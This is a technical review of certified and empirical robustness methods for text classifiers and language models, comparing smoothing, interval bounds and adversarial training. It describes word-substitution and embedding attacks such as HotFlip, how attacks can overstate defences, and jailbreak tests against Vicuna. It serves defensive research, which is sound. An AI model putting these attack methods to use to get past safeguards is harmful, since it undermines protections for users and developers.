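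The rule also certifies too many words because it assumes that the attacker picks words at random. If the true median at 90% masking is four words under that rule, a typical news item has a $p_A$ between about 0.75 and 0.84. The stricter rule would then usually certify three words. This matches the median of three edits that CERT-ED reported on AG News, also with RoBERTa, at a deletion rate of 90%.

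The accuracies, which don't depend on the certification rule, show how much the effect of masking varies by task. On AG News, RoBERTa still identifies the topic of 91% of items when 90% of the words are masked, leaving about four. On SST-2, accuracy falls by 11 points between 30% and 80% masking, and at 90%, with about two words left, it is no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a sentence with one positive word, "love", among neutral ones. If the procedure masks more than half the words, most copies don't contain "love", so the vote becomes unreliable, and pretraining can't recover the opinion from the words that remain.

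Raising the masking rate on AG News from 90% to 95% doubles the largest possible certificate, from six words to twelve, but the median stays the same. A typical item has two visible words instead of four, and its $p_A$ falls from around 0.8 to between 0.61 and 0.64. A model that could identify topics more reliably from two words would get much larger certificates at this masking rate. These experiments don't show whether pretraining gives RoBERTa this advantage, because all the certified results use RoBERTa.

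### Filling in the masked words

Large language models made it possible to have the model itself repair masked text before doing the task. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) uses this approach to certify a model without fine-tuning it, since fine-tuning is expensive and often impossible for outsiders. Existing masking methods did badly without fine-tuning because the model had never learned the task on masked text.

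The procedure first masks random words in many copies of the text, as RanMASK does. The model is then prompted, with a few worked examples, to fill in the gaps with fluent text that keeps the original meaning. The same model classifies each completed copy, and a vote over the resulting labels decides the prediction. For instance, the model might complete "a [blank] film with [blank] acting" as "a good film with fine acting" before classifying the review's sentiment.

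The masking proof still holds because the model fills the gaps using only the visible words, so any attacker's changes that are masked can't influence the completion. Carlini and colleagues used a similar denoising step for images, but they needed a separate diffusion model, while here one language model both fills the gaps and classifies the text.

Filling in masked words works poorly when few words are left, because the model may generate a sentence with a different meaning. At high masking rates, the method instead removes the mask symbols and classifies the remaining words. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a later version from largely the same group, makes this switch at a masking rate of 60%.

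The 2023 experiments used Alpaca, an early instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA. Zhang and colleagues report that when attackers could change 5% of the words, self-denoising beat RanMASK in certified accuracy by 11.5% on SST-2 and 26.3% on AG News. Five percent is about one word in a typical SST-2 sentence and about two in a typical news item. The reported gains are probably relative, not percentage points, because elsewhere in the paper they describe a rise from 57.0 to 64.5 as 13.2%.

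Accuracy on unaltered texts helps separate the two causes of a higher bound (per cent):

| Method, all with Alpaca | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| RanMASK | 84.0 | 82.0 |
| Self-denoising | 90.0 | 84.0 |

In relative terms, self-denoising classified 7% more sentences correctly than RanMASK on SST-2, which could account for more than half of the 11.5% gain. On AG News it classified only 2% more correctly, so most of the 26.3% gain must come from more consistent votes. This assumes that both measurements used the same masking rates, which isn't certain because each method had its own tuned settings.

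The absolute certificates are less reliable than the comparison between the two methods. The 2023 paper refers readers to the RanMASK procedure for certification, including the steps that seem to add an extra word. If the paper's code follows those steps, the error affects both methods and probably doesn't change which one is better.

RanMASK was also at a disadvantage in this test because Alpaca wasn't fine-tuned on masked texts. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on such texts, and it classified 91.1% of news items correctly with 90% of the words masked. Alpaca classified only 85.0% correctly on complete texts. So a larger pretrained model doesn't necessarily have higher bounds, and training on the task can matter more than size.

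### Why attacks on a vote can mislead

Self-denoising also improved empirical robustness. Under an attack that misspells up to 10% of the words, its accuracy on AG News was 70%, compared with 58% for RanMASK. But such figures can greatly overstate the robustness of any method that counts votes. Most text attacks change one word, check whether the model's confidence has dropped, and then decide what to change next. If nearly all the copies vote the same way, changing one word may have no visible effect, so the attack has no basis for choosing the next change.

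Zeng and colleagues showed the problem by testing a version of RanMASK that masks only 5% of the words. Its accuracy under a synonym attack was 68.6% when it counted votes but 13.2% when it averaged the model's scores, which gives the attacker more information. At that masking rate, the proof can't cover even one changed word, because the word stays visible in about 95% of the copies. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging scores when testing whether a defence works.

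Ji and colleagues also tested Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chat model, against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer harmful requests. The attack they used adapts to the defence. Vicuna alone refused 28% of the harmful requests. With self-denoising and 30% of the words masked, it refused 68%, compared with 66% for RanMASK. The small difference suggests that filling in the masked words adds little at that masking rate. These results apply to particular attacks and do not certify robustness.

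### Does CluCERT certify larger changes?

Having a language model complete a thousand copies of every text is slow. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces that step with a faster one. It first uses a language model to rank the words of a text by importance and keeps only the most important. It then creates random variants by swapping some of the remaining words for synonyms, taken from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and from words with similar embeddings. A clustering algorithm groups the variants by meaning, and only the largest group counts in the vote.

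These are the average certified radii, measured in words, from tests on 2,000 examples per dataset with GPT-3.5 as the classifier. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

CluCERT also ran about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising. On AG News, it led self-denoising by 0.43 words, of which clustering contributed 0.13.

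However, there are several reasons to doubt that these radii are proven bounds. The masking proof requires that changing a word has no effect on the masked copies that hide that word. Suppose the attacker changes "great" to "terrible". Self-denoising meets the requirement because it replaces either word with a blank and fills it from the same context. But a synonym search starts from the hidden word, so it might find "terrific" for the original text and "awful" for the altered one. The attack then affects even the copies meant to hide it. The CluCERT proof assumes that the replacement depends only on the masked text, which isn't true of a synonym search.

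Clustering creates another gap. The proof limits how much an attacker can change the vote among all the variants, but CluCERT counts only those in the largest group, and an attack might change which group is largest. The radius also applies to the shortened text, and changing one word of the full text might alter the ranking and so replace several words in the shortened version. Finally, Wang and colleagues use the same kind of approximation as RanMASK for the votes an attacker can change, and they state that it assumes independence.

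CluCERT's results are therefore better read as estimates of how stable GPT-3.5's answers are. All four rows also use the same model, so they compare ways of using a pretrained model and don't measure the effect of pretraining.

### Does masked-word pretraining explain the gains?

Pretraining teaches BERT and RoBERTa to predict masked words. Zeng and colleagues chose them for that reason, expecting a model pretrained on masked text to classify it well. The idea is plausible, but they didn't test it by comparing RoBERTa with a model pretrained in some other way.

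Pretraining only partly matches the conditions of certification. BERT's pretraining masks about 15% of the tokens, while the best certificates on AG News require masking 90% or more. A model that can predict one missing word from six neighbours may not be able to classify a 43-word text from four visible words. Fine-tuning on heavily masked texts trains this ability separately.

CERT-ED deletes words instead of masking them, so RoBERTa sees no mask symbols and no sign of where words are missing. If pretraining with mask symbols were important, RanMASK should be more accurate than CERT-ED at the same rate. With 90% of words removed, RanMASK classified 91.1% of AG News items correctly and CERT-ED 91.7%, a difference within sampling error. However, both models were fine-tuned on their own kind of noise, which may have made up for any difference left by pretraining.

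SAFER also suggests that the benefit is more general. Its copies contain odd synonyms but no gaps, and BERT's certified accuracy was still 5.3 points higher than the better convolutional network's.

Without fine-tuning, the form of the input seems to matter more. Alpaca comes from a model that learned to predict the next word, not to fill in masks. Masking lowered its accuracy by five points on SST-2 and three on AG News, and filling in the masks recovered all of the loss on SST-2 and two points on AG News. The model guesses the missing words from the visible ones, so the completed copies contain no extra information about the original text. If the two methods used similar masking rates, much of the loss therefore probably came from the unfamiliar mask symbols rather than the missing words.

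Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern for images, where adding noise to pretraining raised certified accuracy by only three points if the whole network later trained on noisy images. For text, a direct test would pretrain two transformers of the same size on the same data, one to fill in masked words and the other to predict the next word. After the same fine-tuning on masked texts, any difference in their $p_A$ at 90% masking would measure the effect of masked-word pretraining. A third transformer of the same size, fine-tuned without pretraining, would show how much pretraining of any kind contributes.

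## Does adversarial training raise certified bounds in language models?

Adversarial training raised the proven robustness of small text classifiers in 2019. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on a pretrained language model using a certificate based on the number of changed words, so the evidence for larger models is indirect.

### What would a text version of SmoothAdv need?

SmoothAdv trains an image network on the altered image that most reduces the correct answer's average probability over noisy copies. With random masking in place of Gaussian noise, the attack would have to find the text

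$$\hat{x} = \underset{d(x',x)\,\leq\, r}{\arg\max}\; \Big(-\log \mathbb{E}_{M}\big[F(M(x'))_y\big]\Big).$$

Here $M$ masks random words, $F(M(x'))_y$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class on a masked copy, and $d$ is the number of words the attacker has replaced.

An image attack can change every pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but a text attack has to replace whole words. A 40-word text and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow two million single-word replacements. Testing each of them on eight masked copies would take 16 million runs of the model to find only the first replacement for one training text.

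HotFlip, an attack from 2018, estimates the effects instead. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of word $i$, then replacing that word with $w$ changes the loss by roughly

$$(e_w - e_{x_i}) \cdot g_i,$$

where $e_w$ and $e_{x_i}$ are the embeddings of the new and old words. One gradient computation per copy is therefore enough to rank all two million replacements. The estimate is rough, because the embeddings of two words can be far apart, so a careful attack would still test the best candidates. Testing 20 candidates on eight copies for each of three replacements takes 480 runs per training text, before the network has learned anything from it.

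Heavy masking makes the estimate worse, because the gradient for a word is zero in any copy that hides it. If the procedure masks 90% of words, there is a 43% chance that all eight copies hide a given word, and the attack then has no information about the effect of replacing it. Image attacks don't have this problem, because every pixel contributes to every noisy copy.

Even a successful search might raise certificates less for text than for images. Noisy copies of an altered image look much like noisy copies of the original, so training on one should help with the other. But a masked copy that shows a replaced word could never have come from the original text. Suppose the attacker replaces three words in a 100-word text and each copy keeps ten. About 73% of the copies hide all three replacements, and noise-matched training could have produced the same copies without any search. The other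 27% contain words that never appear when certifying the original text. Training on them can raise $p_A$ only indirectly, perhaps by making the network less dependent on any single word.

Random synonym substitution, the noise that SAFER uses, is closer to the image case. When the synonym sets of a word and its replacement largely overlap, most random copies of the altered text could also have been generated from the original text. A text version of SmoothAdv might therefore do better with this kind of noise.

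The best-known smoothing methods for text don't use adversarial training. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, list seven smoothing methods published between 2020 and 2023. Six train on random variants of the texts, and one of those six adds an interval loss. The seventh, self-denoising, leaves the model unchanged. Two later methods, CERT-ED and AdaptDel, fine-tune on random deletions. A less prominent paper may have combined adversarial training with a word-level smoothing certificate.

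### Random variants and interval training

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) left adversarial training out of their comparison because searching for adversarial examples at every training step would have been too slow. They tested robustness with a genetic attack, which keeps a set of candidate texts and repeatedly alters and combines them. The attack took over three hours on 1,000 film reviews. At that speed, one pass over the 25,000 training reviews in IMDB would take about three days.

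They compared three kinds of training that required less compute. Normal training used the original texts. Augmented training added four random variants of each text, made by swapping words for similar ones. IBP training minimized a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and an upper bound on the loss under any permitted combination of swaps. The attacker could replace every word that had a similar word in a fixed table, which allowed about $10^{31}$ versions of the median review.

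The results below are for a convolutional network on IMDB and, on SNLI, a simpler network that adds up word vectors. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the attacker may change only the second sentence. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, certified |
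|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Augmented | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| IBP | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

Augmented training raised accuracy under attack by 27 points on IMDB and 28 on SNLI, but it hardly changed certified accuracy on IMDB and added only about five points on SNLI. Its accuracy under attack on SNLI came within seven points of IBP training's, so anyone who looked only at the attacks would have thought it provided most of the robustness gain there. IBP training reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the data took two to four times as long as in normal training.

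The true robust accuracy of the augmented IMDB network could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. Certified accuracy can be low because a stronger attack would succeed or because the interval bounds are too loose to prove that it would fail, and Jia and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right.

Pretraining by itself helped the interval certificates little. When Jia and colleagues computed the intervals directly from pretrained GloVe word vectors, they certified no convolutional network on more than 52.2% of the development reviews. To do better, they had to add a trainable layer that moves similar words closer together before the interval calculation.

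### Checking every variant

Proof by enumeration avoids loose bounds. If an attacker can make only a few thousand versions of a sentence, one can run the classifier on all of them. This check is exact because it either finds a permitted change that alters the answer or certifies that none exists.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) used this method to evaluate adversarial training in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. (Huang of CERT-ED is a different person.) They trained shallow convolutional networks on AG News and on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. The attacker could replace characters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard or, in one experiment, words with synonyms. It could make up to three changes per text on SST and two on AG News.

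For adversarial training, they used HotFlip to find a damaging version of each text as training went on, and gave equal weight to the losses on the original and altered texts. The columns below show accuracy under HotFlip, followed by the accuracy that exhaustive checking proved (per cent):

| Training | SST, typos | SST, synonyms | AG News, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.5 / 10.3 | 71.3 / 69.8 | 75.4 / 65.1 |
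| Random variants | 37.8 / 13.7 | 72.7 / 71.6 | 77.5 / 72.0 |
| Adversarial | 74.9 / 25.8 | 76.8 / 74.6 | 85.5 / 81.6 |
| IBP | 73.1 / 73.1 | 77.2 / 76.5 | 87.1 / 87.1 |

Adversarial training raised proven accuracy in all three experiments, by 15.5, 4.8 and 16.5 points. Training on random variants added only 3.4, 1.8 and 6.9 points, so searching for damaging changes helped. Accuracy on unaltered texts barely fell, and on AG News it rose from 89.5% to 90.5%. These results are the clearest evidence that adversarial training can raise a proven bound for text.

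The first column also shows that an attack can greatly overstate robustness. After adversarial training, the SST network appeared robust to typos on 74.9% of sentences, but exhaustive checking proved this for only 25.8%. For example, changing "seen" to "sern" in a negative remark about having seen something a million times made one network classify the remark as positive, and HotFlip had missed that change. With up to three typos, a sentence could have as many as 1.4 million versions, compared with about 5,000 for three synonyms. The attack missed far more when it had more versions to search, which also made it less useful for training.

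IBP training has the highest proven accuracy in all three experiments, because its loss covers all the permitted changes at once. Its lead over adversarial training is 47 points for typos on SST but only about two for synonyms. IBP training lowers ordinary accuracy, from 79.8% to 74.2% in the typo experiment on SST.

Enumeration can't show whether adversarial training raises certified bounds for larger models and larger changes. Huang and colleagues could not check every version of a text with three typos on AG News, and allowing any word as a replacement creates far more versions than allowing a few neighbouring keys. Interval bounds don't take more computation as the number of changes grows, but they were very loose for networks trained without IBP. Even with normal training, word embeddings that place synonyms close together raised by up to 33 percentage points the share of sentences that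 interval bounds could verify.

### Adversarial training on top of a pretrained encoder

Casadio and colleagues came closer to pretrained language models by certifying a small classifier that runs on a pretrained transformer's output. The transformer, such as Sentence-BERT, converts each sentence into a single vector, and the classifier, which has about 10,000 parameters, sorts the vectors into two classes. The proof does not cover the much larger transformer.

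They used two datasets in which a wrong answer could do harm. The classifier has to recognize when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine in one, and medical questions in the other.

The certification method first makes variants of a sentence with typos, changed words, or rephrasings by a language model. It embeds all the variants and draws a box around the resulting vectors. A verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. Success is measured by the share of boxes for which the verifier finds a proof.

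An upright box can contain a lot of empty space. If three variants have the vectors (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.7), they lie on a diagonal line, but the smallest upright box around them is a square. Casadio and colleagues rotate the box to fit the points more closely, which removes empty regions that the classifier would otherwise have to get right.

Their adversarial training searches inside these boxes. Starting from a sentence's vector, the attack takes repeated gradient steps to increase the loss, and moves the vector back into the box whenever it leaves. This search takes little compute because it involves only the small classifier. They compared the method with training on the variants themselves and with ordinary adversarial training, which searches within a fixed distance of each sentence's vector in every direction.

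Adversarial training with attacks inside the boxes generally produced the largest share of verified boxes. Training worked best with boxes built from the variants generated by Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences, even when the boxes used for certification were built from other kinds of variants. So adversarial training can raise a deterministic bound for a classifier that depends on a pretrained model, if the attack searches a region that fits the data.

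The choice of verifier helps explain why adversarial training worked here. Marabou, one of the verifiers Casadio and colleagues used, can resolve each ReLU exactly and so avoids the loose intervals of IBP. This is computationally feasible for a classifier with 10,000 parameters, but not for a transformer with a hundred million.

Proving robustness within a box of vectors is still far from proving it for sentences. Most points in the box aren't the vector of any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply. Running the encoder shows whether a particular paraphrase is inside, but then one could run the classifier on it too. The certificate is therefore useful only if it covers paraphrases that nobody has checked, and nothing limits how far editing a few words can move a sentence's vector.

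The researchers therefore measured how many new variants fall inside verified boxes. They found that smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer unseen sentences. Boxes built from variants were easier to verify and contained more unseen sentences than balls of a fixed size, partly because of their shape and partly because their size suited the data.

A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. In one example, a user says they like chatting to humans and asks whether they are talking to one. Vicuna rephrased this as a question about whether the listener enjoys conversation. If the encoder places the rephrased question in the same box as the original, the verified classifier is certain to misclassify it as a question about whether the listener is a machine.

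Interval methods that start from the words themselves avoid this gap, because their first intervals contain every permitted replacement. Casadio's survey includes one such study that used adversarial training, by Welbl and colleagues (2020). However, they wanted to prove that a model doesn't become more confident when someone deletes words from its input, which is weak evidence about whether its answer would survive an attack.

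### Training BERT for a larger certificate

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) certified BERT itself against synonym substitution. Its method, CISS, combines interval bound propagation (IBP) with Gaussian smoothing. A small convolutional encoder converts the text to a vector, and IBP calculates the greatest distance $\hat{R}$ that permitted substitutions could move that vector. CISS then adds Gaussian noise to the vector, passes many noisy copies through a decoder and BERT, and takes the most common prediction as the answer.

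The vote gives a certified radius $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ around the vector, as it would for an image. If $\hat{R} \leq R$, no permitted substitution can change the answer. The certificate applies to actual texts because $\hat{R}$ accounts for every substitution in the table, unlike a box around a few known variants.

The intervals only have to pass through the small encoder. When Zhao and colleagues applied IBP to all of BERT, the bounds became too loose to certify anything.

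CISS doesn't use adversarial training. After ordinary training on noisy vectors, it adds a penalty whenever the certificate fails or succeeds by less than a margin $m$:

$$\gamma \cdot \max\{0,\; \hat{R} - R + m\}.$$

The penalty trains the encoder to keep similar words close together, which reduces $\hat{R}$, and trains the rest of the network to vote more consistently, which increases $R$. MACER used a similar penalty on $R$ for images but didn't need $\hat{R}$, because the size of a change to an image doesn't depend on the network.

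All the methods below used the same synonym table, and the attacker could replace any number of words. The attack, called ASCC, searches the space between the embeddings of a word's synonyms and then picks actual words. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Yelp, certified | Yelp, under attack | IMDB, certified | IMDB, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | none given | 50.09 | none given | 5.68 |
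| IBP, small convolutional network | 83.81 | 84.45 | 68.60 | 74.80 |
| SAFER, with BERT | 80.63 | 80.63 | 69.20 | 69.20 |
| CISS, with BERT | 90.58 | 91.72 | 76.45 | 78.29 |

CISS's certified accuracy is about ten points higher than SAFER's on Yelp and seven points higher on IMDB. SAFER's certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack are identical, so Zhao and colleagues may have used the certified figure for both. CISS also scores between 74% and 83% on texts that an attacker has already paraphrased or edited. Zhao and colleagues label these figures certified in the table's caption but describe one of them as empirical in the abstract. The proof covers only word substitutions, so these figures don't certify robustness to paraphrasing or editing.

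SAFER's 69.20% is also much lower than the 87.35% its own paper reported for BERT on the same reviews. Zhao and colleagues used a larger and more complicated synonym table, in which chains of synonyms connect many unrelated words. This change in threat model thus made a difference of 18 points, more than twice CISS's lead on IMDB.

CISS differs from SAFER in its architecture, noise and loss, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. Zhao and colleagues came closer to isolating it by varying the weight $\gamma$ of the penalty within CISS. When they raised $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 4, certified accuracy rose from 48% to 75% on IMDB and from 73% to 90% on Yelp. Changing the noise level $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 4 made almost no difference, presumably because the encoder can scale its vectors to suit the noise.

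Training can therefore greatly raise the certified bound of a system built on a pretrained language model. But that increase came from minimizing an upper bound on the damage, while adversarial training relies on a search for attacks, which gives only a lower bound. When the attacker had many options, the small networks of 2019 gained much more from training with upper bounds than from training with searches.

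### SmoothAdv in embedding space

Searching over words for an attack takes a lot of computation, and the usual way to avoid it is to attack the embeddings instead. The attack adds a small vector to each word's embedding, following the gradient as an image attack does. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a smoothed text classifier. Its method, RSMI, is the closest of these methods to a text version of SmoothAdv.

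RSMI adds Gaussian noise at several layers of BERT or RoBERTa. In training, it averages the predictions over several noise samples, computes the gradient of the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that average, and moves the word embeddings one step in the direction that raises the loss. This is essentially SmoothAdv's objective with a single attack step. RSMI also uses the gradient to find and mask the most influential words.

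Moon and colleagues tested RSMI against three attacks that replace words. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy (%) on unaltered texts, then its average accuracy under the three attacks, and none of these figures is certified.

| Training | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93.1 / 8.1 | 93.9 / 51.1 |
| FreeLB, adversarial training on embeddings | 93.2 / 29.3 | 95.1 / 51.7 |
| Training on word-level adversarial examples | 94.4 / 37.3 | 94.0 / 71.1 |
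| SAFER | 93.2 / 38.8 | 93.6 / 66.6 |
| RSMI without masking at test time | 93.3 / 51.0 | 94.1 / 76.1 |
| RSMI | 93.0 / 77.5 | 94.3 / 81.5 |

FreeLB is a poor substitute for word-level examples here, especially on AG News, where it adds less than one point. It is also unstable. Over three training runs on IMDB that differed only in their random starting values, RoBERTa's accuracy under one attack ranged from 0.2% to 17.3% with FreeLB and from 69.5% to 73.4% with RSMI. A change to the embeddings that raises the loss may not resemble any word replacement, so the network can learn to resist it without becoming robust to real edits.

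Some of RSMI's advantage may come from making attacks harder to run. RSMI classifies a text in two stages, with extra random masking if the first vote is too close. The two-stage procedure raised accuracy under one attack from 64% to 74%, and Moon and colleagues explain that it makes the best direction of attack harder to estimate. However, they averaged scores in the second stage instead of counting votes, to give the attacks more information.

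In another experiment, such randomness made a defence look more robust than it was. A model that masked one random word resisted 13% of the attacks when it classified a single masked copy. When it averaged its predictions over 50 copies, which made its responses more predictable, every attack succeeded.

RSMI has a theorem that gives a certified radius in embedding space, but Moon and colleagues don't report how many test texts it certifies. They also acknowledge that an altered text isn't guaranteed to stay within the radius. The theorem also doesn't seem to match the method. It averages over the noise separately at each layer, while RSMI passes the noise through the whole network and averages only the final predictions, which can give a different result. For example, if one layer adds noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability to a value of 0 and the next layer squares the result, averaging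 after each layer gives 0, while averaging only at the end gives 1.

The theorem doesn't cover the masking either, although masking accounts for 26 of the points that RSMI gains on IMDB. Which words get masked depends on the gradient at the input text, so an attacker could change the selection by editing the text. RSMI thus shows that a SmoothAdv-like objective is practical for pretrained language models, but not that it raises their certified bounds.

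### Continuous attacks on large models

Continuous adversarial training uses embedding attacks to train large language models. Xhonneux and colleagues introduced a version for safety training in 2024. The attack shifts the embeddings of a harmful request to make a harmful answer more likely, and the training teaches the model to refuse anyway. This takes far less computation than searching for actual tokens at every training step.

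The natural test of such training is how often jailbreaks still succeed, which measures empirical robustness. Certifying robustness would also require a method that bounds the worst case, such as smoothing, and a rule for converting distances between embeddings into numbers of tokens.

Certificates for large models do exist, but some of them cover only random changes. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, studied classification tasks with three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. They changed the layout of prompts or added typos and other marks at random, and asked how far the model's score for each possible answer would shift. In the simplest version of their theory, the shift on all $m$ prompts stays below

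$$\epsilon = C + c\,\gamma\sqrt{2n \ln\!\left(\frac{2m}{\phi}\right)}$$

with probability at least $1-\phi$. Here $C$ is the largest average shift over the prompts, $c$ limits the random change to each of the $n$ input values, and $\gamma$ limits how fast the score can change.

If random changes push a score in a consistent direction, subtracting a constant from the score reduces $C$ in the formula and so improves the certificate. Zhou and colleagues prefer this correction to adversarial training, which needs correct answers to train on and much more computation.

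A bound of this kind offers little protection against someone who searches for a bad prompt. Suppose one random rewording in a thousand changes the model's answer. A certificate that a random rewording has at least a 99% chance of leaving the answer unchanged would be correct, but an attacker who tried a few thousand rewordings would probably succeed. In randomized smoothing, by contrast, the small failure probability comes only from the defender's sampling, so an attacker can't exploit it by trying more prompts.

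### Which experiment would settle the question?

A direct test would train the same transformer in four ways, starting from either random or pretrained weights and using either noise-matched or adversarial training. All four models would then get the same word-level certificate. Existing work fills the cells unevenly:

| | Noise-matched training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Small convolutional networks, certified by Ye and colleagues with SAFER | Small convolutional networks, certified by Huang and colleagues through enumeration |
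| Pretrained start | BERT and RoBERTa, certified with SAFER, RanMASK, CERT-ED and AdaptDel | RoBERTa with RSMI, without certified accuracy; small classifiers on pretrained encoders, certified by Casadio and colleagues in embedding space |

The top row is only approximate, because small text networks often start from pretrained word vectors. Figures in different cells are not directly comparable, because the papers use different networks, datasets and threat models. The 2019 experiments on images did not include a pretrained network with noise-matched training. That combination is the best documented one for text, where the missing result is a word-level certificate for a pretrained network after adversarial training.

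IMDB with 90% of words deleted would be a good first dataset for comparing the four models, because CERT-ED's median certificate there is well below the maximum of six edits. On the spam dataset the median is already at that maximum, so all four models might look the same.

The experiment should report certified accuracy at every radius from zero to six, because pretraining and adversarial training helped at different radii on images. A transformer that starts from random weights will probably classify fewer reviews correctly, which would lower its certified accuracy at every radius. Reporting the share of correct answers that have a certificate would show whether its votes are also less consistent. Publishing the distribution of $p_A$ would reveal improvements too small to change the whole-number radius.

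Suppose adversarial training raised certified accuracy at a radius of three by ten points when starting from random weights, but by only two when starting from pretrained weights. Most of its benefit would then overlap with that of pretraining, as it seems to for images at small radii. If it added ten points in both cases, the two methods would be complementary. A fair comparison would tune each model equally thoroughly and train each one several times to show how much of the difference is due to chance.

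The deletion rate also needs to vary, because a model that handles missing words better could use a higher rate and so have a higher maximum certified bound. Testing three rates would require 12 models. At the speeds reported for CERT-ED, certifying 1,000 reviews would take 40 to 100 minutes per model, or less than a day for all 12. Adversarial training would take nearly all the compute.

A fair comparison would also include a model trained with the same amount of computation, but using a larger number of random copies of each input and a penalty for inconsistent predictions across them. On CIFAR-10, training with that penalty matched or beat SmoothAdv at moderate noise without using attacks. It would be easier to use with text because it needs no search over words.

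## Can robustness be put in during pretraining and survive fine-tuning?

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, and developers usually have to repeat it for every task. If they could make a language model robust once, during pretraining, everyone who adapted it later would benefit. That hope combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Pretraining makes later robust training work better.
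- Robustness learned in pretraining persists after ordinary fine-tuning on unaltered texts.
- The pretrained network comes with a proven limit on how fast its output can change.

Experiments on images support the claim about later robust training, and the kind of pretraining matters. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2024) compares adversarial fine-tuning of image models after ordinary pretraining and after robust pretraining. Methods that train only a small part of the network failed or did much worse after ordinary pretraining. Using CLIP, a large model pretrained on captioned images, didn't solve the problem. Qiu and colleagues similarly found that a network pretrained on clean images needs retraining throughout, not just in its final layer, to handle noise. This could matter for language models too, because developers often fine-tune only a small share of their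 weights.

### Text classifiers became easier to attack

In image models, pretraining on a mix of clean and noisy pictures kept certified accuracy high after fine-tuning on clean ones. In *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2024) studied text classifiers shared on Hugging Face. From 45,688 classifiers, they chose ten fine-tuning chains, each pairing a model with one fine-tuned from it, mainly for their popularity and documentation.

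They attacked every model with six methods, including misspelling words, replacing words with synonyms and rephrasing sentences, on 100 reviews from each of four datasets. The attack success rate is the share of altered texts that a model gets wrong. They averaged this rate over the 24 combinations of attack and dataset, then subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.

The fine-tuned model was easier to attack in all eight pairs with a BERT-type architecture, with an attack success rate 16.84 percentage points higher on average. It was harder to attack in the two pairs based on Electra, another pretrained transformer. The paper's abstract gives an average increase of 12.60 points, which would fit all ten pairs if the rate fell by about four points in each Electra pair.

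On average, 79% of the texts that worked as attacks on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because about half of all attacks succeeded.

The increase may partly reflect a change of task instead of a loss of robustness. The two largest increases, of more than 30 and 35 points, came from fine-tuning a hate-speech classifier to detect harassment in Spanish tweets and a financial-sentiment classifier to identify environmental, social and governance topics. Neither new task involves judging English film reviews, so both models may misclassify even unaltered reviews. The attack success rate counts every wrong answer on an altered text, including those the model would have got wrong without the alteration. Three of the eight BERT-type pairs start from the same financial model, so they aren't independent.

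Electra is pretrained to detect words that another network has replaced, which might help it withstand word substitutions. But two pairs are too few to show that the architecture or its pretraining explains the difference.

These results are empirical, and Qin and colleagues don't report that any of the original models had adversarial training. The results show how fine-tuning affected any resistance the models already had, but not whether it erases robustness that was trained deliberately. A better test would be to adversarially pretrain a model, fine-tune it on unaltered texts, and certify it on the same task before and after fine-tuning.

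### Capping how fast a transformer can change

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025, *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*) enforced a Lipschitz bound $K$ while training transformers from scratch, so the output changes by at most $K$ times the size of the change in the input.

A matrix's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Newhouse and colleagues therefore cap this value after every training step. Suppose a matrix has singular values of 3, 1 and 0.5, and the cap is 2. Spectral normalization scales the whole matrix down, giving 2, 0.67 and 0.33. An ideal cap would lower only the largest value, giving 2, 1 and 0.5.

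Computing all the singular values at every step would be slow. The researchers' own method, spectral soft cap, approximates the ideal cap by applying two simple polynomials to the matrix, which replace each singular value $s$ as follows:

$$s \;\to\; t = s - \alpha s^3, \qquad t \;\to\; t + \alpha t^3.$$

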